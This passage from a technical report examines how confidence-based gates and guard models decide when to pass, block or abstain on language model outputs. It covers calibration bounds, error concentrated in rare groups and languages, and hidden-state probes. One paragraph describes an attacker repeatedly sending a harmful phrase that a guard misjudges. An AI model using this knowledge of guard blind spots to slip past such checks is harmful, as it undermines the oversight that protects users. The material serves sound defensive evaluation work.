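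Their more successful approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more likely, then corrects for the change. Suppose a trigger phrase occurs in one ordinary input in a million, and the tester includes it in one input in ten. Each harmful reply to the phrase then counts as 0.00001 of a case. If 1,000 test inputs produce 100 such replies, the estimated probability of a harmful reply to an ordinary input is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million.

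Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs on very small language models with one to four layers. The outputs had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and the estimates were checked against about 4.3 billion random samples. Importance sampling beat ordinary sampling, but it needs an exact description of how inputs arise. In these experiments each input token was drawn independently, whereas no operator has such a description of real users' messages. Importance sampling also fails if it never finds an input that triggers the output.

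An attacker can make a rare input common. Someone who finds a harmful phrase that the guard scores at 0.01 can send it a thousand times a day, even if ordinary users rarely write it. The gate makes the same confident error each time, so the low error rate that the operator measured on ordinary traffic no longer applies.

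## What a calibration sample guarantees, and for which inputs

If an operator tries many pairs of limits on a calibration sample and keeps the best pair, the gate will probably do worse on new outputs, because that pair's result on the sample was partly due to chance. With a statistical correction, the operator can put an upper bound on the true error rate. But the bound applies to the average over all outputs, so a rare kind of input can have a far higher error rate while the average stays within the bound.

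### From a labelled sample to a pair of limits

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, give the steps for a model that either answers or abstains. They choose a single threshold, but the same steps work for the two limits of a band:

1. Fix the candidate pairs of limits, a target α for selective risk and an acceptable chance δ of being wrong.
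2. Label a sample of outputs that played no part in building the score.
3. For each pair, count the $m$ outputs that the gate decides and the $e$ errors among them, and compute an upper confidence bound on selective risk.
4. Among the pairs whose bound is at most α, keep the one with the highest coverage. If there is no such pair, report that the target is unattainable with this score and sample.

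The usual bound in step 3 is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is exact for counts of independent errors:

$$U(e, m; \delta') = \text{the } (1-\delta') \text{ quantile of the Beta}(e+1,\; m-e) \text{ distribution}$$

The upper bound on the error rate is the true error rate at which the probability of $e$ or fewer errors in a sample of size $m$ is $\delta'$. With no errors, the bound is $1 - \delta'^{1/m}$.

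Each bound has a small chance of being too low, so trying more pairs makes it more likely that at least one bound fails. The operator can correct for this by computing each of the $K$ bounds at $\delta' = \delta/K$. The chance that any of them fails is then at most $\delta$, and if none fails, whichever pair the operator picks meets the target.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 labelled outputs, three candidate bands, a target of 3% and δ = 5%:

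| Band | Decided | Errors | Error rate in the sample | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 900 | 25 | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 800 | 12 | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 650 | 5 | 0.8% | 1.9% |

The first band meets the target in the sample, but its true error rate could plausibly be above 4%. The operator therefore chooses the second, which has 80% coverage. Dong and Shinnou also offer a simpler bound, Hoeffding's, which adds $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta')/2m}$ to the sample error rate. This bound is 6.6% for the second band, and an operator using it would reject all three bands.

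The pseudocode in the same paper omits two safeguards that the proof depends on, so a developer who copies it does not get the proven guarantee. The pseudocode takes its thresholds from the calibration scores instead of from a list fixed in advance, and it computes every bound at δ instead of δ/K.

The proof also assumes that the labelled outputs and all future ones are independent draws from the same source. In practice, the chatbot, prompt template, guard, and mix of users, topics and languages must all stay the same.

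### Certified limits in two applications

The MAPIE example searches for both limits of a band. It uses random numbers as the judge's scores, mostly high for made-up answers and mostly low for correct ones, so it illustrates the method without testing a real judge. The limits must meet three targets together, with 90% confidence. At least 85% of the answers below the lower limit must be correct, at least 80% of those above the upper limit must be made up, and the judge may abstain on at most 20% of answers. Unlike a single target for selective risk, these targets treat the two kinds of error separately.

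Three of the 19 candidate pairs of limits passed, and the one with the fewest abstentions was 0.40 and 0.50. On the test data, 92.9% of the answers it accepted were correct, 87.3% of those it flagged were made up, and it abstained 8.1% of the time. Choosing by the calibration sample's results alone would have set both limits to 0.40, with no abstentions. With those limits, 82.8% of the flagged answers were made up in the calibration sample and 80.6% in the test data, just above the target.

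The formula for the random scores implies a true figure of 81.25%, so that choice was safe. The method rejected it because the sample was too small to show that it was safe. To get the guarantee, an operator with few labels must often use the fallback for cases that the gate could have decided.

In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin apply the same kind of bound to a system that checks whether language models misquote the Qur'an and the Hadiths (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did). Their score measures disagreement among seven model outputs, so it needs no token probabilities. They chose the threshold on a 60/40 split of the data and certified settings at which the system abstained on about 44% of quotations and had a measured accuracy of 94% on the rest. The certified accuracy must be lower, because the bound on the error rate is always above the measured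 rate.

### Bounds on an expected rate

Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker promise. It bounds the expected loss on the next case, averaged over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. *CORA* (2026) uses it for agents that operate a phone's screen. The gate executes an action if its risk score is at most τ, and the loss $L_i(\tau)$ is 1 if it executes a harmful action and 0 otherwise. From $n$ labelled cases, the operator picks the largest τ for which

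$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\right) \le \alpha$$

The extra 1 counts the next case as a certain failure. With no harmful actions in the sample, 99 cases are enough to meet a 1% target. The Clopper-Pearson bound needs 299 decided cases for the same target at 95% confidence, because it must hold for nearly every calibration sample, not just on average over them.

The formula in *CORA* bounds harmful executed actions as a share of all the actions the agent proposes. With α set to 0.01, if the gate executes only a tenth of the proposed actions, up to 10% of the executed actions could be harmful without breaking the guarantee. *CORA* however says that this setting ensures that on average at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful.

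The method also requires a loss that can only rise, or only fall, as the threshold moves. Selective risk can both rise and fall, because moving a limit changes both the errors and the number of decided cases. The theorem also covers only a single threshold. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety layer for medical summaries, uses conformal risk control to set a single threshold. To search a two-dimensional grid, as one would for a band, it uses Learn-then-Test, which tests candidate settings as separate hypotheses.

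### When the sample rarely yields any limits

*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) examines what such guarantees deliver when labels are scarce. Seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters solved grade-school mathematics problems, with 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. To certify an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence across 20 candidate thresholds, the Clopper-Pearson method needs at least 51 accepted answers, even if none of them is wrong.

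Balaji set the target at three quarters of each model's error rate and repeated the calibration 1,000 times with different splits of the data. For one of the scores, which combined statistics of the answer's token log-probabilities, the method returned a threshold in 0.2% to 22% of the repetitions, depending on the model, and accepted nothing in the rest.

Rare success also weakens the guarantee for the operator who does get a threshold. A method with δ = 10% may fail in 10% of calibration samples, and returning nothing never counts as a failure. If the method returns a threshold in only 5% of samples, every one of those thresholds could be too lax. In general,

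$$P(\text{risk above target} \mid \text{a threshold was returned}) \le \frac{\delta}{P(\text{a threshold is returned})}$$

In one of Balaji's simulations, the method returned a threshold in 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those thresholds missed the target. Most misses were small. In the settings with enough misses to measure, the typical miss exceeded the target by 4% to 12%, so a target of 10% would give a true error rate of 10.4% to 11.2%.

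Balaji improves on this by ordering the thresholds from strict to lenient before looking at the calibration labels, then testing each at the full δ until one fails. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it passes the first one on the list that is truly too risky. The chance of that is at most δ, so δ doesn't need to be divided by $K$. The first threshold must accept enough cases for the test to pass. With the same target, this method raised average coverage from 5% to 16%. For a band, the operator could order the pairs from the widest band to the narrowest.

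More labels help if the score ranks answers well. In a simulation with a 16% error rate and a target of 12%, a score with an AUROC of 0.76 needed about 200 labelled problems to yield a threshold most of the time, and about 500 to cover half the answers. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems were not enough to cover half.

### Errors concentrated in a rare group

Suppose a gate decides 10,000 labelled outputs and gets 100 wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, and with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 1.2%. Now suppose 200 of these outputs are in Welsh, and the gate got 80 of those wrong.

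| Group | Decided | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The 1.2% bound is still valid, but it describes an output drawn at random from all the traffic. A Welsh speaker who uses the chatbot every day does not see a random sample of that traffic.

To guarantee an error rate for Welsh, the operator needs a bound calculated from the Welsh cases alone. If the gate makes no errors in 300 decided cases, the 95% bound is about 1%. With no errors in 30 cases, it is about 9.5%. A single error raises the number of cases needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 473. If Welsh makes up 2% of the traffic, a random sample has to contain about 15,000 decided outputs to include 299 Welsh ones. Collecting Welsh outputs on purpose takes far less labelling, but the operator has to know in advance which group to collect.

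An average guarantee can also fail if the mix of inputs changes. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice science questions with a token-probability score, the negative log-probability of the option the model chose. They set one threshold for a 10% error budget on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard questions to half. Qwen3-4B exceeded the budget in 47% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, neither model exceeded it in any trial.

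The original difficulty levels came from the same score as the threshold, which could have exaggerated the effect. When another model's score defined difficulty, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

Even without any change in the mix, the single threshold exceeded the budget in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the intended 5%. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration sample, but Clopper-Pearson bounds become more conservative with small samples. The excess more likely arose because they tried 100 thresholds without dividing δ by 100, and because they counted a failure whenever the test-set error rate exceeded 10%, which can happen by chance when the true rate is below 10%.

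### When abstaining lowers a group's accuracy

Widening the band usually raises accuracy among the cases the gate still decides. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) prove that it lowers accuracy among those cases for some groups.

For a classifier with two labels, they define the confidence in a verdict with probability $p$ as

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

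The margin of a case is $c$ if the verdict is right and $-c$ if it is wrong. Confident errors therefore have large negative margins. A gate that requires a confidence of at least τ abstains on all margins between −τ and τ. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the margins, meaning the share of cases at or below each value, the accuracy among decided cases is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

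The theorem requires the distribution of the margins to be symmetric around its mean and the logarithm of $F$ to be concave up to the mean, a property that Jones and colleagues call left-log-concavity. Bell curves and symmetric mixtures of two bell curves meet both conditions. Under these conditions, raising τ never lowers accuracy on the remaining inputs if accuracy without abstention is at least 50%, and never increases it if accuracy without abstention is below 50%.

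The next table shows two groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1 in the first group and −0.5 in the second.

| Minimum probability of the verdict | Accuracy, first group | Accuracy, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no abstention) | 84% | 31% |
| 0.88 | 96% | 18% |
| 0.98 | 99% | 9% |

Most verdicts in the second group are confidently wrong, and the right ones tend to be less confident. Widening the band therefore removes a larger share of the right verdicts than of the wrong ones. If the first group is much larger, overall accuracy still rises, so the operator doesn't notice the problem.

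A second theorem relaxes the symmetry condition. If accuracy rises with τ for a symmetric distribution, it still rises when the distribution is skewed towards positive margins, and if it falls, it still falls when the skew is towards negative margins. The theorems don't cover other skews. They also use the same τ for both labels, so they apply only to bands centred on 0.5, and a band from 0.02 to 0.80 has to be checked separately.

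Jones and colleagues tested abstention on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, and looked at the group with the lowest accuracy in each. In CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour, that group's accuracy started below 50% and fell with more abstention, as the theorem predicts. Results were mixed in three datasets, including one of toxic comments. In MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%, which widened the gap between them from 12 to 20 percentage points.

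Guard models can also fall below 50% accuracy. Qwen3Guard-8B was right on only 33.8% of Young's newly written prompts. If its margins on those prompts meet the theorem's conditions, widening the abstention band around 0.5 would make its remaining verdicts even less accurate.

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained the model to minimise the loss of whichever group currently had the highest loss. Accuracy then became similar across groups, and abstention improved it in every group. This method requires group labels for the training data and the ability to retrain the model, and an operator who buys access to someone else's guard has neither.

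### The Confidence Gate Theorem

The theorem of Jones and colleagues depends on the shape of the margin distribution. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives a condition that an operator can check without assuming any shape. Let $A(t)$ be the accuracy among cases with a confidence of at least $t$. Raising the threshold never lowers $A(t)$ if and only if there are no inversions, meaning that for any two thresholds $t_1 < t_2$, the accuracy among cases between them is no higher than $A(t_2)$.

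The proof takes one line of algebra. The cases above $t_1$ consist of those above $t_2$, which make up a share $w$, and the slice between the thresholds, which has accuracy $S$. Therefore

$$A(t_1) = w\,A(t_2) + (1-w)\,S$$

This average is greater than $A(t_2)$ exactly when $S$ is, so raising the threshold from $t_1$ to $t_2$ lowers accuracy exactly when $S$ is greater than $A(t_2)$. For example, suppose 90 of 100 verdicts with confidence between 0.8 and 0.95 are right, but only 80 of 100 above 0.95 are. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 then lowers accuracy from 85% to 80%.

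Doku calls the condition straightforward and considers it valuable as a test before deployment. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) had stated the same condition a month earlier under the name "rank-calibration".

To run the test, the operator sorts labelled cases into confidence zones and looks for a zone that is more accurate than the cases above it. In Doku's data on 10,000 hospital stays that a model assigned to care pathways, accuracy rose from 23% in the lowest of five zones to 94% in the highest. A wide zone can hide an inversion inside it. Guard scores often crowd into the last few hundredths, so the zones there should be narrow. The operator should also test passed and blocked outputs separately, and do the same for each group, because pooled data can hide an inversion within a group.

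Doku also claims that whether the condition holds depends on what causes the errors. They can come from sparse data, such as a new user about whom the system knows little, or from changed circumstances, such as a user whose tastes are now different. Doku tested both cases on film ratings, using the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. With new users, the typical error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 stars as the system withheld up to 25% of its predictions, starting with the least certain. With ratings from a later period, where a count of old ratings can't reflect later changes, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 when the system withheld 10%, then rose to 1.035 at 25%.

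Disagreement among five copies of the model worked better on the later ratings. Withholding the 25% of predictions with the most disagreement reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001, although the error rose slightly at one point as more predictions were withheld.

These differences are small, and Doku presents the explanation as an empirical hypothesis, not as part of the theorem. None of the experiments used a language model, but a similar pattern is plausible for a token-probability gate. A model may spread its probability over several answers when asked about something it rarely saw in training, but if a country has changed its prime minister since the model was trained, the old name can still get a probability of 0.99.

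### Separate limits and their cost in labels

The most direct way to handle unequal groups is to give each one its own thresholds. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by type of harm. Its guard uses a model's hidden states, not its token probabilities, and has a separate threshold for each of 29 risk categories. It uses different sets of thresholds for prompts and replies, and for text and images. In one version, a text prompt counts as phishing from a probability of 10%, but as attempted unauthorised access only from 87%. Across all versions, the thresholds range from 10% to 99%.

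The table of thresholds gives no confidence bounds or numbers of examples. In one version's set for prompts with images, 20 of the 29 thresholds are exactly 10%, which may be the lowest value the developers tried. To certify a 1% error rate in all 29 categories at once, with 95% confidence and one fixed pair of limits per category, an operator would need 634 decided cases without an error in each category, or 18,386 in total.

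Salem and colleagues measured how much group guarantees reduce coverage. Their full method corrects for the number of groups and uses a broader group's limit when a narrow group's own limit is missing or too strict for the question. When the mix of questions stayed the same, the method reduced the share of questions answered from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 29% to 8% for Gemma-3-4B. Qwen's error rate among answered questions fell from 7.0% to 1.8%. The error budget was 10%, so much of that caution was unnecessary.

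Random mistakes in the labels make the method abstain even more often. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, Qwen answered only 8.5% of questions under the single threshold. One-sided mistakes would be more dangerous, because if annotators overlook unsafe replies, the operator counts too few errors and the bound comes out too low.

Class-conditional conformal prediction sets a separate threshold for each true label. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) shows why this might be useful. An image classifier listed several possible labels for each picture, and the list contained the right label 89.8% of the time overall, close to the 90% target. But it contained the right label for 99.2% of flamingo pictures and only 50.8% of water jug pictures.

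A class needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ examples to get a usable threshold. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and every list includes the class, as *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) notes. Even above that minimum, the true coverage for the class can fall well below the target. With 10 examples and a 90% target ($\alpha = 0.1$), there is about an 11% chance that it is below 80%.

In a risk gate, the true labels are "safe" and "unsafe". With at least 19 known unsafe outputs, the same calculation can give a lower limit below which at most 5% of unsafe outputs are expected to fall. If one output in 1,000 is unsafe, a random sample of about 19,000 would contain that many. The guarantee limits the share of unsafe outputs that get through, so it holds however common unsafe outputs are. A new kind of attack can still break it, because it depends on the kinds of unsafe output.

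Ding and colleagues save labels by pooling classes with similar score distributions and giving each cluster one threshold. This often brought classes closer to their targets than one shared threshold or one per class. But the method needs some examples of a class to assign it to a cluster, so the rarest classes get the threshold computed from all the data, whose guarantee holds only on average across inputs.

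Marcondes e Resende and Graziadei (2026), in *ReCIRC*, estimate how risk changes with the threshold for each input rather than for fixed groups, then adjust the threshold so that every input has roughly the same estimated risk. The guarantee on average risk holds even if these estimates are poor. In eight tests, three of them on synthetic data, the method had the lowest average risk in the worst-off group. None of the tests involved language models. For a kind of input missing from the labelled data, the estimate can only be a guess based on other inputs.

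### New labels after a change

When the inputs or the model change, the operator has to calibrate again. Salem and colleagues measured how many new labels this takes when Llama-3.1-8B moves from one set of multiple-choice questions to another with a 10% error budget:

| Labelled questions from the new set | Share of questions the model may answer |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
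| 250 | 68% |
| 500 | 70% |

With 25 questions, no threshold can pass, because at this target and 95% confidence the bound requires at least 29 correct answers in a row. With the old threshold, Llama answered 29% of the new questions, but Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered none.

Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the questions. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, its error rate on the questions it answered was 20.3%, twice the budget. Recalibrating the threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

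Without recalibration, the old certificate offers little protection on harder tasks. Balaji applied thresholds from the mathematics problems to science, common-sense and logic questions, in 72 combinations of model, task and score. The error rate exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. The typical error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the rate without a gate.

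The distribution also changes if the system uses the score to pick the best of several answers. Balaji had two models write up to 32 solutions per problem and kept the highest-scoring one. For the token-probability score, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.78 to 1.12 times the target with one model, and from 0.92 to 1.25 times with the other. These figures come from the small share of runs in which the method returned a threshold. Calibrating on answers selected in the same way restores the guarantee, but in most cases almost no answers then passed.

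Sometimes the operator can reweight the old labeled examples instead of labeling new ones. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests this on requests to a virtual assistant, some of them outside its scope. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the old limits gave a precision of 75.3%. Giving those requests more weight in the calibration sample restored precision to 93.5%, but coverage fell to 45.5%. The operator has to know or estimate the new share, and precision was lower when the share was estimated.

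Reweighting cannot help if the requests look the same but the right decisions have changed, for example because the operator has adopted a stricter policy. With a 5% change, fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved coverage. With a 10% change, the recalibrated system abstained on everything. The operator may also not notice the change for a long time. After 2,000 checks, monitoring had detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time, and by then users had already received the outputs that the gate passed.

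## Which other signals catch what the band misses

Widening the abstention band can catch more confident errors, but it also holds back every correct output with the same scores. In Huang and colleagues' counts, about a quarter of the tuned Mistral-7B's most confident answers were wrong, so a gate that abstained on all its most confident answers would hold back about three right answers for every wrong one.

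*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson et al., 2026) shows an extreme case. For many trivia questions, all of Qwen3-4B's sampled answers had the same meaning, so their semantic entropy was zero. Some were right and others wrong. No pair of limits can separate outputs with equal scores, so the gate needs information that the score does not contain.

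### Classifiers that read hidden states

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The model derives its token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state, and much of the information in the earlier layers never reaches those probabilities. Trained on labelled examples, a probe like the one in the Gemini cascade can predict errors from these hidden states.

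Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested probes on errors that sampling cannot expose. They sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. The table gives average AUROCs for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on science and trivia questions.

| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
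|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Probability the model gives to "True" when asked about its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe trained on the same set, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The low figure for semantic entropy is almost automatic, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed, and agreement means low entropy. That selection does not guarantee a low figure for token probabilities, but theirs is 0.56, barely better than chance. The probes lost accuracy too, but they still ranked most self-consistent errors as riskier than right answers.

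The second model reads the first model's answer, and a probe on the second model's hidden states gives another score. The final score is a weighted average of this score and the one from the first model's own probe. This helps because models tend to make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. When a 72-billion-parameter model checked the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best weight for the smaller model's probe was zero, so the final score used only the larger model's probe.

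As models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, while other errors became much rarer.

An operator of a closed model cannot read its hidden states, but can run its answers through an open model and read that model's hidden states instead. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses this approach to check whether the documents supplied with a question support the answer. The probe scored 0.894 with all tasks pooled, but only 0.859 on average within a task. Unsupported answers are more common in some tasks than in others, so a probe can raise its pooled score by detecting which task an answer comes from.

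### Whether a probe works on new material

A probe is only useful for rare inputs if it works on material unlike its training data, and the evidence on this conflicts. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports near-random performance outside the training distribution, even between similar sets of questions. The detector in *ICR Probe* (2025), which tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer, keeps an AUROC of at least 0.66 on unseen datasets. In *HACK* (2025), probes lost less than 5% when the researchers changed the prompts used to elicit errors, but changing the prompts is a smaller shift than changing the subject.

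*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) found that probes on hidden states can do worse than confidence scores on questions from a new domain. The suggested explanation is that the thousands of numbers a probe uses form unfamiliar patterns there, whereas a confidence score reduces them to one familiar quantity.

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) trained detectors on a mixture of hidden states, attention patterns and token probabilities from six models. Every detector lost accuracy when moved between English and Arabic versions of the same questions. Token probabilities were systematically lower in Arabic, so limits chosen on English answers would make a gate abstain more often in Arabic, even if the answers were no worse. The researchers rescaled each language's features separately, which requires a batch of examples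 in the new language but no labels.

### Entropy combined with a trained probe

Phillips and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state just before the answer begins, so it predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. A logistic regression then combined the probe's output with a measure of uncertainty. These are the AUROCs on trivia questions:

| Model | Token probabilities | Semantic entropy | Probe | Probe and token probabilities | Probe and semantic entropy |
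|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.664 | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.826 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.632 | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.504 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.753 | 0.796 |

For a token-probability gate, adding the probe raised the average from 0.646 to 0.806. The probe alone averaged 0.801, so it accounted for nearly all of the gain. With Ministral, adding the probe made both uncertainty measures worse. On medical questions, it lowered the AUROC for semantic entropy from 0.772 to 0.628.

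A likely reason is that the researchers fitted the combination on the probe's training questions. A probe looks more accurate on those questions than on new ones, so the combination gives it too much weight. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge a mild bias of this kind. An operator can avoid it by fitting the weights on questions outside the probe's training set.

The probe was most useful when the operator wanted a low error rate. On biomedical questions, no threshold on Ministral's entropy scores brought the error rate below 15% while still letting through a useful share of answers. Adding the probe lowered this minimum. However, each test set had only 150 questions, so error rates at low coverage are estimated from a few dozen answers.

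### Agreement and evidence in a composite gate

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a gate that needs only the model's text. It samples three answers and calculates the share $A$ that agree. It also rewords the question and measures how far the new answer overlaps with the old one, $P$. The third quantity, $C$, is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied documents. The gate abstains if

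$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3} > 0.55$$

Hintsanen tested the gate with three OpenAI models on 50 questions, ten each of five kinds. The gate let through every answerable question. When two documents contradicted each other, the models should have abstained, but the gate passed seven of ten answers from each of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. With only ten such questions per model, the true rate for each could be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

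The models had picked one document's answer and kept to it. $A$ was at least 0.67, $P$ at least 0.46 and $C$ at least 0.26. Even these minimums together give an $S$ of only 0.54. The evidence check made matters worse, because the answer's words appeared in one of the documents.

Telling these two models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented all ten errors on conflicting documents, but they then refused one of the ten answerable questions. Adding the gate to this instruction did not change their overall results. It raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 94% to 96%, a difference of one question.

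On 100 questions without documents, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained 62 times under the instruction and 100 times with the gate. This shows that the gate abstains when documents are missing. It doesn't show that the gate recognises false answers, because $C$ is zero without documents, so the gate answers only if $A + P$ is at least 1.35, and because the test counted every answer as an error, even a true one.

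Hintsanen proposes a separate check for contradictions between documents. Any evidence check also has to run on answers outside the band, because an operator who retrieves documents only when the gate abstains won't catch the confident errors.

That makes cost important, and the composite gate with the instruction needs about 22 calls to the model per question. Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, compared the running time of cheaper methods on an 8-billion-parameter model:

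| Method | Time per token | AUROC on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 24.1 ms | – |
| Hidden-state detector | 24.4 ms | 0.755 |
| Second model that checks whether evidence supports the answer | 48.2 ms | 0.748 |
| Semantic entropy with five samples | 120.5 ms | 0.741 |

The test split has only about 123 questions, so the differences in AUROC mean little. But the differences in time are large enough to affect which check an operator can run on every answer.

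### Known and unknown capitals

A detector of unfamiliar inputs helps decide whether the model should attempt a question at all. Wagner (2026) argues in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* that this differs from judging whether an answer is correct, and that ordinary confidence mostly reflects correctness.

The clearest test uses matched groups of three items about one kind of fact, such as capitals. One item links a country to its capital, another links the same country to a wrong city, and the third concerns a real country that the model has probably learned little about, such as Nauru or Comoros. All three have the same form, so a detector cannot succeed by flagging unusual wording.

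For Gemma 2 2B, Wagner used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a hidden state into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The detector's score combines the 16 features that best identified unknown items in the calibration groups. For Qwen2.5-3B, Wagner applied an ordinary probe directly to the hidden state. The table shows how well each signal separated known from unknown items.

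| Facts | Model | Groups | AUROC, internal signal | AUROC, output uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Gemma 2 2B | 59 | 0.978 | 0.552 |
| Languages | Gemma 2 2B | 28 | 0.931 | 0.418 |
| Currencies | Gemma 2 2B | 28 | 1.000 | 0.549 |
| Capitals | Qwen2.5-3B | 59 | 0.802 | 0.522 |
| Languages | Qwen2.5-3B | 28 | 0.870 | 0.452 |

Wagner classified countries as "unknown" based on their prominence before testing the model, and counted any answer to an unknown item as an error, even if it was right. The AUROC of 0.978 therefore measures how well the signal separates prominent countries from obscure ones, which may not match what Gemma knows. In a subset of 30 groups matched by population, a simple measure of prominence did no better than chance, while the internal signal still reached 0.96. Prominence alone is thus an unlikely explanation, but the comparison does not test whether Gemma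 knew each capital.

Wagner also certified an error rate for a complete gate that labels items true, false or unknown. With capitals and languages pooled, one of the 51 groups that the gate answered contained an error, which gives an upper bound of 7.4% with 90% confidence, below the target of 10%. A second group with an error would have raised the bound to 10.1%, and the gate would have failed.

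Wagner left out currencies after seeing that the gate could not reliably separate true from false for them, and notes that the certificate depends on this choice. Three kinds of fact allow seven selections. Dividing the permitted 10% chance of failure by seven, as one would for seven candidate thresholds, raises the bound to about 11.6%.

The advantage is smaller on questions that people actually ask. Wagner tested five models on Reddit questions, half of which rested on a false assumption. Probes detected the false assumptions with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73, while classifiers trained on output confidence scored 0.50 to 0.58. A classifier given only the words of the question scored 0.59. On another benchmark, where the unanswerable questions are often philosophical, probes scored 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier using only the words scored 0.87.

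### Obscure people in SpanUQ

Rare subjects do not defeat every detector. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, trained a probe of about 25 million parameters to find the separate claims in an answer and give each an uncertainty score. It adds less than 3% to the running time. They grouped the biographies in their test set by the monthly Wikipedia page views of the person described:

| Monthly page views | Biographies | Claims | AUROC |
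|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | 52 | 1,386 | 0.953 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 84 | 2,150 | 0.951 |
| Under 10,000 | 64 | 1,416 | 0.937 |

However, the training and test data came from the same five sources. The training set included 1,750 biographies, and about 30% of the people in the full collection were obscure. The result shows that a probe can handle obscure people after training on other obscure people, but not how it would handle a kind of input missing from its training data.

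The labels also leave out the errors that matter most here, which are false claims the model repeats consistently. For each claim, a language model checked 20 sampled answers and recorded what share of those mentioning the subject contradicted the claim. If every answer repeats a false claim, that share is zero and the claim is labeled certain.

Five people judged 2,000 claims against outside sources and found about 372 of them false. Fewer than 20% of the samples contradicted about 91 of these false claims, roughly a quarter. A probe that predicted the labels perfectly would give all 91 a low uncertainty score.

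The probe still reduced errors as judged by people. Setting aside the most uncertain 20% of claims lowered the error rate among the rest from 18.6% to 10.5%. Setting aside 60% lowered it only to 6.3%, which fits with the model consistently repeating some false claims.

### A band plus a familiarity test

These results suggest a gate that combines the usual band on the risk score with a familiarity test, which estimates from the input whether the model was trained on enough similar inputs for its score to be meaningful.

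| | Score below the band | Score in the band | Score above the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | pass | fallback | block |
| Unfamiliar input | fallback | fallback | block or fallback |

The choice in the last cell depends on how much harm a needless refusal does. The two tests can also have different fallbacks, such as sending an ambiguous reply to a person and using retrieval for an obscure subject.

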